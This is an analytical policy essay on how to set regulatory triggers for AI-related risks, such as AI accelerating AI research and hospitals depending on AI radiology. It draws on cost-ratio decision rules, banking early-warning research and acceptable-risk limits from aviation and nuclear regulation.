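The company then slowed down somewhat. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a start on following the laws he would like to see. The threshold did not require the company to slow down, so the company could drop these measures without breaching that part of its policy.

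Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose great benefits. Anthropic has also said that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined and others could verify it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If rivals kept going, a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk.

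Critics reply that Anthropic has a large stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals otherwise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thought the threshold had been crossed before the company said so (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

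Anthropic eventually declared that the threshold had been crossed, although it could have cited the wide error bars to dispute this. The action was the weaker part of the rule. Anthropic would bear the cost of a pause, and it had also chosen the threshold, held most of the evidence and removed the pause in advance. Regulators of structural risk would face a similar conflict if, for example, the ministry that paid for reserve radiologists also decided when hospitals needed them. A separate body could measure dependence, and a law could set the minimum response.

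### Outside verification and limits on pace

Outside evaluators can already challenge a company's claims. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Anthropic's outside evaluators may also disclose that the company has redacted material and whether their findings depend on it, but readers still cannot judge the redacted evidence.

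*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. More routinely, evaluators could give a regulator the unredacted report in confidence, as banks do with sensitive data. Mehta also proposes that laboratories publish their own risk figures next to those from a standard table, so that anyone could see a suspicious difference. Mehta warns that a government could misuse such information to spy on or punish companies, and recommends legal limits on its use and a regular vote on whether to renew the system.

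Verification is of little use if no one can act on the result. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress doubled in speed, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. The government would need some interim power, or the limits might take effect only after the surge they were meant to slow.

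Amodei also wants a legal speed limit, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to develop. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by a third to a half. The wait would have to be 180 days to cancel out a doubling of the pace. These figures overstate the effect of a wait, because older models could keep helping during it.

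A limit on capability growth would affect dependence only indirectly, since hospitals could keep replacing radiologists with existing models. But slower progress would give regulators more time to respond to each reading, and in the earlier reverse stress test, slower growth in dependence raised the usable trigger.

### Triggers based on jobs and wages

Governments already tie income support to published labour statistics, though not because of AI. American states must extend unemployment benefits when the share of covered workers claiming them averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months.

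Neither rule suits slow change. Suppose the share of workers claiming benefits rises by half a point a year, from 4.5% to 5% to 5.5%. The last figure is only 116% of the average of the first two, so extended benefits would not start. Sahm's rule can also give false alarms. It triggered in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed within a year.

Proposals for AI have mostly specified what support to provide but not what would trigger it. Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) mentions no unemployment rate or wage level at which these would begin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that measures safety advocates have supported, including collecting data on AI's labour effects, are no longer enough. A November 2025 Senate bill by Josh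 Hawley and Mark Warner would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. These reports would provide an indicator, but it would miss people whom firms never hired, and reduced hiring may be how AI's effect is showing up so far.

An automatic trigger is easier to justify for income support than for limits on AI deployment. People who lose their jobs need money whether AI or high interest rates caused the loss. A limit on AI makes sense only if AI is the cause, and labour statistics rarely show whether it is. A government could therefore start the payments automatically and require officials to publish a decision on whether to limit AI in the affected occupations.

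The indicator would need separate figures for each critical occupation. The United States has roughly 40,000 radiologists in a labour force of about 170 million. If all of them lost their jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points.

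## How the costs of acting too early and too late set the threshold

Two officials can agree on the chance of a crisis and still disagree about whether to act, because they worry about different mistakes. Much of the dispute between the five views comes from this difference. People who want evidence before acting worry about burdening hospitals and firms for nothing, while people who favour a precautionary default worry about irreversible losses. A record of crises would not settle which mistake is worse, so the Basel economists needed their two-thirds requirement.

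### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to pay for a reserve of radiologists in case hospitals lose the AI that reads their scans. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Let *M* be the net loss from a miss, where the ministry doesn't act and a preventable crisis follows. *M* equals the harm of the crisis minus the cost of the safeguard.

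If the ministry acts, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that no crisis was coming and it has wasted *F*. If it does not act, there is a chance of *p* that it loses *M*. Acting is cheaper on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the reserve costs €10 million and a crisis would do €210 million of harm, *F* is 10 and *M* is 200. A miss is then 20 times as costly as a false alarm, and the ministry should act when the chance of a crisis exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

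| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of a crisis exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

At a ratio of 20 to 1, the ministry breaks even if 20 of every 21 warnings are false, so an alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. The rule can also be used to infer preferences that nobody has stated. In the earlier example of expert estimates, a government tolerated a crisis risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If it pays for a safeguard only above that risk, it is treating a miss as 999 times as costly as a false alarm.

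Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, connect this reasoning to the work of the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950. They argue that once a model gives the probability of a financial crisis, the threshold on that probability should depend only on the costs of the two errors. Researchers more often fit the threshold to past crises. In simulations, the fitted thresholds varied with the data and on average did worse on new data than thresholds based on costs, although the difference was usually not statistically significant.

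A regulator can therefore choose a probability threshold for an AI crisis before any such crisis has happened. It still has to work out what level of dependence produces that probability, which is much harder without a record of past crises.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The rule assumes that the safeguard prevents all of the harm. If the reserve would prevent only half of it, the ministry gets €105 million of protection for its €10 million, and the threshold doubles to 9.5%. Waiting for stronger evidence can also raise the threshold, because a reserve started late may prevent less harm. If the ministry acts so late that the reserve would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the reserve is worth buying only if the chance of a crisis exceeds 48%.

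The probability and the costs also have to cover the same period. If the €10 million buys ten years of protection, the threshold is a 4.8% chance over ten years, or about 0.5% a year.

Stating the two costs in euros makes them look easier to compare than they are. A limit on AI might delay some cancer diagnoses, while a crisis would harm other patients, whose scans would go unread. A lasting loss of human influence has no obvious price. Treating it as infinitely bad doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and Sunstein's objection to precaution applies.

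### When the probability is only a range

Suppose experts can say only that the chance of a crisis lies between 1% and 20%. The 4.8% threshold is inside that range, so the ministry needs a way to decide without settling on one probability.

Under an expected-cost rule, the ministry weights each estimate by how likely it thinks that estimate is to be right. If the true figure is either 1% or 20%, the ministry should act when it thinks 20% has more than about a one in five chance of being right.

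Under a worst-case rule, the ministry assumes that the chance is 20%. Doing nothing would then cost €42 million on average, against €10 million for the reserve, so it acts. (A stricter version ignores probability and looks only at the worst outcome. It favours the reserve however unlikely the crisis is.)

Under a minimax-regret rule, the ministry compares the average cost of each choice with that of the best choice had it known the true chance. The difference is the regret. If the chance is 1%, doing nothing costs €2.1 million on average, so the regret from buying the reserve is €7.9 million. If the chance is 20%, the regret from doing nothing is €32 million. The ministry again chooses to act, because that option has the smaller maximum regret. With these costs, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range, 10.5%, with the threshold.

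The rules differ more when the ministry uses them to set a trigger. Suppose both estimates rise in proportion to the share of scans that AI reads without human review, reaching 1% and 20% when that share is 40%.

| Rule | Trigger (share of scans without review) |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, with a 10% weight on the higher estimate | 66% |
| Expected cost, with a 20% weight on the higher estimate | 40% |
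| Minimax regret | 18% |
| Worst-case probability | 10% |
| Worst outcome, whatever its probability | 0% |

These triggers all use the same costs and the same experts. Under the worst-case rule, the most alarmed expert controls the result, since doubling the higher estimate would lower the trigger from 10% to 5%. The minimax regret rule is nearly as sensitive, and its trigger would fall from 18% to 9%. The expected-cost rule seems best when experts can defend their weights, because only that rule considers how plausible the extremes are. When they can't, minimax regret is a reasonable fallback because it at least considers both ends of the range.

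### What waiting is worth

So far the ministry has had to choose once and for all. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more changes the calculation when one of the options is irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, while one who commits now to keeping the forest forever gets 320 or 60. An owner who clears it at once cannot reverse the decision. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

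Letting a skill disappear through dependence on AI resembles clearing the forest. Suppose hospitals that stop training radiologists cannot restart. Full protection costs €10 million, including €2 million for the first year of training. No crisis can happen during that year, and drills will show whether the chance of a later one is 1% or 20%. The ministry thinks the higher figure is 10% likely to be right, so the average chance of a crisis is 2.9%, well below the 4.8% threshold.

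| Choice | Average cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.1 |
| Commit to full protection now | 10 |
| Pay for the first year, then continue only if the chance is 20% | 4.7 |

The trial year has the lowest expected loss, although the ministry would have done nothing if it had followed the simple rule. The trial is better than doing nothing as long as the average chance is above about 2.1%. The threshold has fallen by more than half because the ministry can undo the safeguard but not the harm.

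The result reverses if the safeguard is the irreversible part. Suppose the €10 million would buy a backup system that the ministry could never resell but could still install in time a year later. If the two estimates were equally likely, the average chance would be 10.5%, more than twice the threshold. But waiting a year to learn the true figure would cut the average cost from €10 million to about €6 million.

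The OECD points out that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because governments can't recover money spent on prevention and can't easily undo warming. Many safeguards against AI dependence also involve both, so irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early.

Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything from it. Regulators learn little about the risk of an AI crisis from four quiet years, but could learn a lot from a year of drills. Even then, the value of waiting to learn may be modest. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same may hold for AI, where people disagree widely about how bad a loss of human influence would be.

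### How bank economists made their preferences explicit

Researchers who predict banking crises have had to state openly how they weigh acting too early against acting too late, because their results depend on it. In *Monitoring banking sector fragility*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1999) built a model that estimates the probability of a crisis from economic data and lets officials set the alarm according to how much they fear each error. They recommended that economists and officials develop such systems together. But stating a preference does not correct poor probability estimates, and their model would have missed the 1997 crises in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea.

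Leaving the preference out has worse effects. *Cross-Country Empirical Studies of Systemic Bank Distress* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2005) reviews an influential study that chose each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio. The three indicators with the lowest ratios gave no signal in 73 to 79% of the observations from the two years before a banking crisis.

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, put the preference into a formula:

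loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

The weight θ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more concern about misses. An indicator counts as useful only if using it leads to a lower loss than either always acting or never acting would.

Under this formula, the best threshold depends heavily on θ. In the earlier test results for the credit gap, the best threshold listed is 10 percentage points with equal weights, but it drops to 2 once θ passes about 0.55.

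Alessi and Detken thought that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, at least before the financial crisis. A central banker who misses a boom can soften the crash afterwards with low interest rates and emergency lending. One who acts on a false alarm is blamed for ending good times. Even a central banker who acts correctly may face criticism, because nobody sees the crash that was prevented. These costs fall largely on the official and may differ greatly from the costs to society.

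Five years later, Detken helped lead an expert group for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risk across the financial system. In *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014) assumed that officials after the crisis feared misses at least as much as false alarms. As they raised θ, the weight on misses, from 0.5 to 0.7, their best threshold for the credit gap fell from 3.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The Basel Committee's threshold of 2 points lies within that range.

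The group also noted that officials can use a more sensitive alarm if they keep its warnings private, since a false alarm then leads only to an internal review. An AI regulator could set a low threshold for an internal investigation and a higher one for public action, though secrecy would reduce the accountability that guided discretion is meant to provide.

θ applies to error rates, though readers can easily mistake it for the cost ratio. Because crises are rare, one missed crisis quarter changes the miss rate much more than one false alarm changes the false alarm rate. By Sarlin and von Schweinitz's conversion, if a crisis is approaching in 10% of quarters, a θ of 0.5 implies that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and a θ of 0.7 implies 21 times.

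In *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Sarlin therefore included the frequency of crises in the formula. In *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) replied that this makes the results too sensitive to small changes in the preference and harder to use. For structural AI risk, nobody knows the frequency, so nobody can convert θ into costs, and officials would do better to state the cost ratio directly.

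### Acceptable risk in other industries

Many regulators set a maximum acceptable risk without using the cost ratio. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from the accident record. Engineers had observed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. They aimed for no more than one accident from such faults per ten million flight-hours and divided that among an assumed 100 kinds of failure, which gives a limit of one per billion flight-hours for each kind.

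AI regulators have no accident rate to start from, but they could divide an overall risk limit in the same way. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a hospital crisis, and hospitals rely on ten AI suppliers. If each supplier could add a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total might approach 1 in 100. To stay within the limit, each supplier could add only about 1 in 10,000.

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk. Regulators look at the risks people already take in activities such as driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. Many limit an individual's yearly chance of death to one in a million, but they agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending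 on the industry and country.

Some limits reflect a judgment about how bad it would be to act too late. The Dutch nuclear limit requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely, so it treats one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. A similar rule for AI would be stricter about one system used by every hospital than about ten systems that each serve some of the hospitals and fail separately.

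British nuclear rules treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the wider British approach requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This design could suit AI dependence because people would have to agree in advance only on the extremes, and could argue about costs in between case by case.

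### From acceptable risk to a trigger

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect acceptable risk to AI capabilities, which companies can measure. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. It sets the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level unless the company added safeguards.

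Koessler and colleagues argue that if companies fix the acceptable risk in advance, they can't decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. They add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets companies treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. But companies would have a reason to produce low risk estimates, and the estimates are unreliable anyway. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also recommend a larger safety margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

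The proposal concerns single models, but a regulator could apply the same method to society's dependence on AI instead of a model's abilities. The reverse stress test described earlier already provides a simple model of how dependence leads to harm in a hospital. The scope would have to widen, however, because most structural harm is indirect. In one example, Koessler and colleagues limit a risk threshold to harm that comes directly from developing, releasing or using a model, which would exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

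They also usually prefer to measure the risk that AI adds. For structural risk, a regulator should measure the total risk that all suppliers and hospitals add, since each one's contribution may look negligible.

### Who should choose the cost ratio

Companies are poorly placed to choose the ratio, because false alarms harm them while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. That is probably true, but regulators have interests of their own. The central bankers Alessi and Detken describe feared blame for false alarms, and a health official who had just experienced an AI outage might fear misses far too much.

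A better arrangement would have a legislature set the ratio and a separate agency estimate the probability. Voters could then hold politicians responsible for the value judgement, and experts could correct the estimate without reopening that judgement. The legislature should hear from patients who benefit from AI as well as those who would suffer in an outage. It could ask them, for example, how many times they would pay for a reserve that wasn't needed in order to have one when it was.

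Asking about the ratio and the probability separately would also show which of the two people disagree about. Two experts might both put the chance of a crisis at 2%, but one wants to act because she thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while the other wants to wait because he thinks it is only 20 times as bad. More research on the probability would lead them to the same decision only if it moved their shared estimate below 1% or above 4.8%.

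They could make progress on the cost of a false alarm, which a government can measure without a crisis. The government could require human sign-off in a few hospitals for a year and record the extra staff time, the delays and any missed diagnoses. If sign-off cost a quarter of what the second expert assumed, that expert's ratio would rise from 20 to roughly 80 and the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. Both experts would then support requiring sign-off.

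People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on a safeguard if it costs little enough. The worried and sceptical groups described earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 0.12%, respectively. By the cost-ratio rule, both should support a safeguard that would prevent the catastrophe for less than about 1/830 of the harm, and both should reject one that costs more than a fifth of it. They should disagree only about safeguards that cost between those two amounts.
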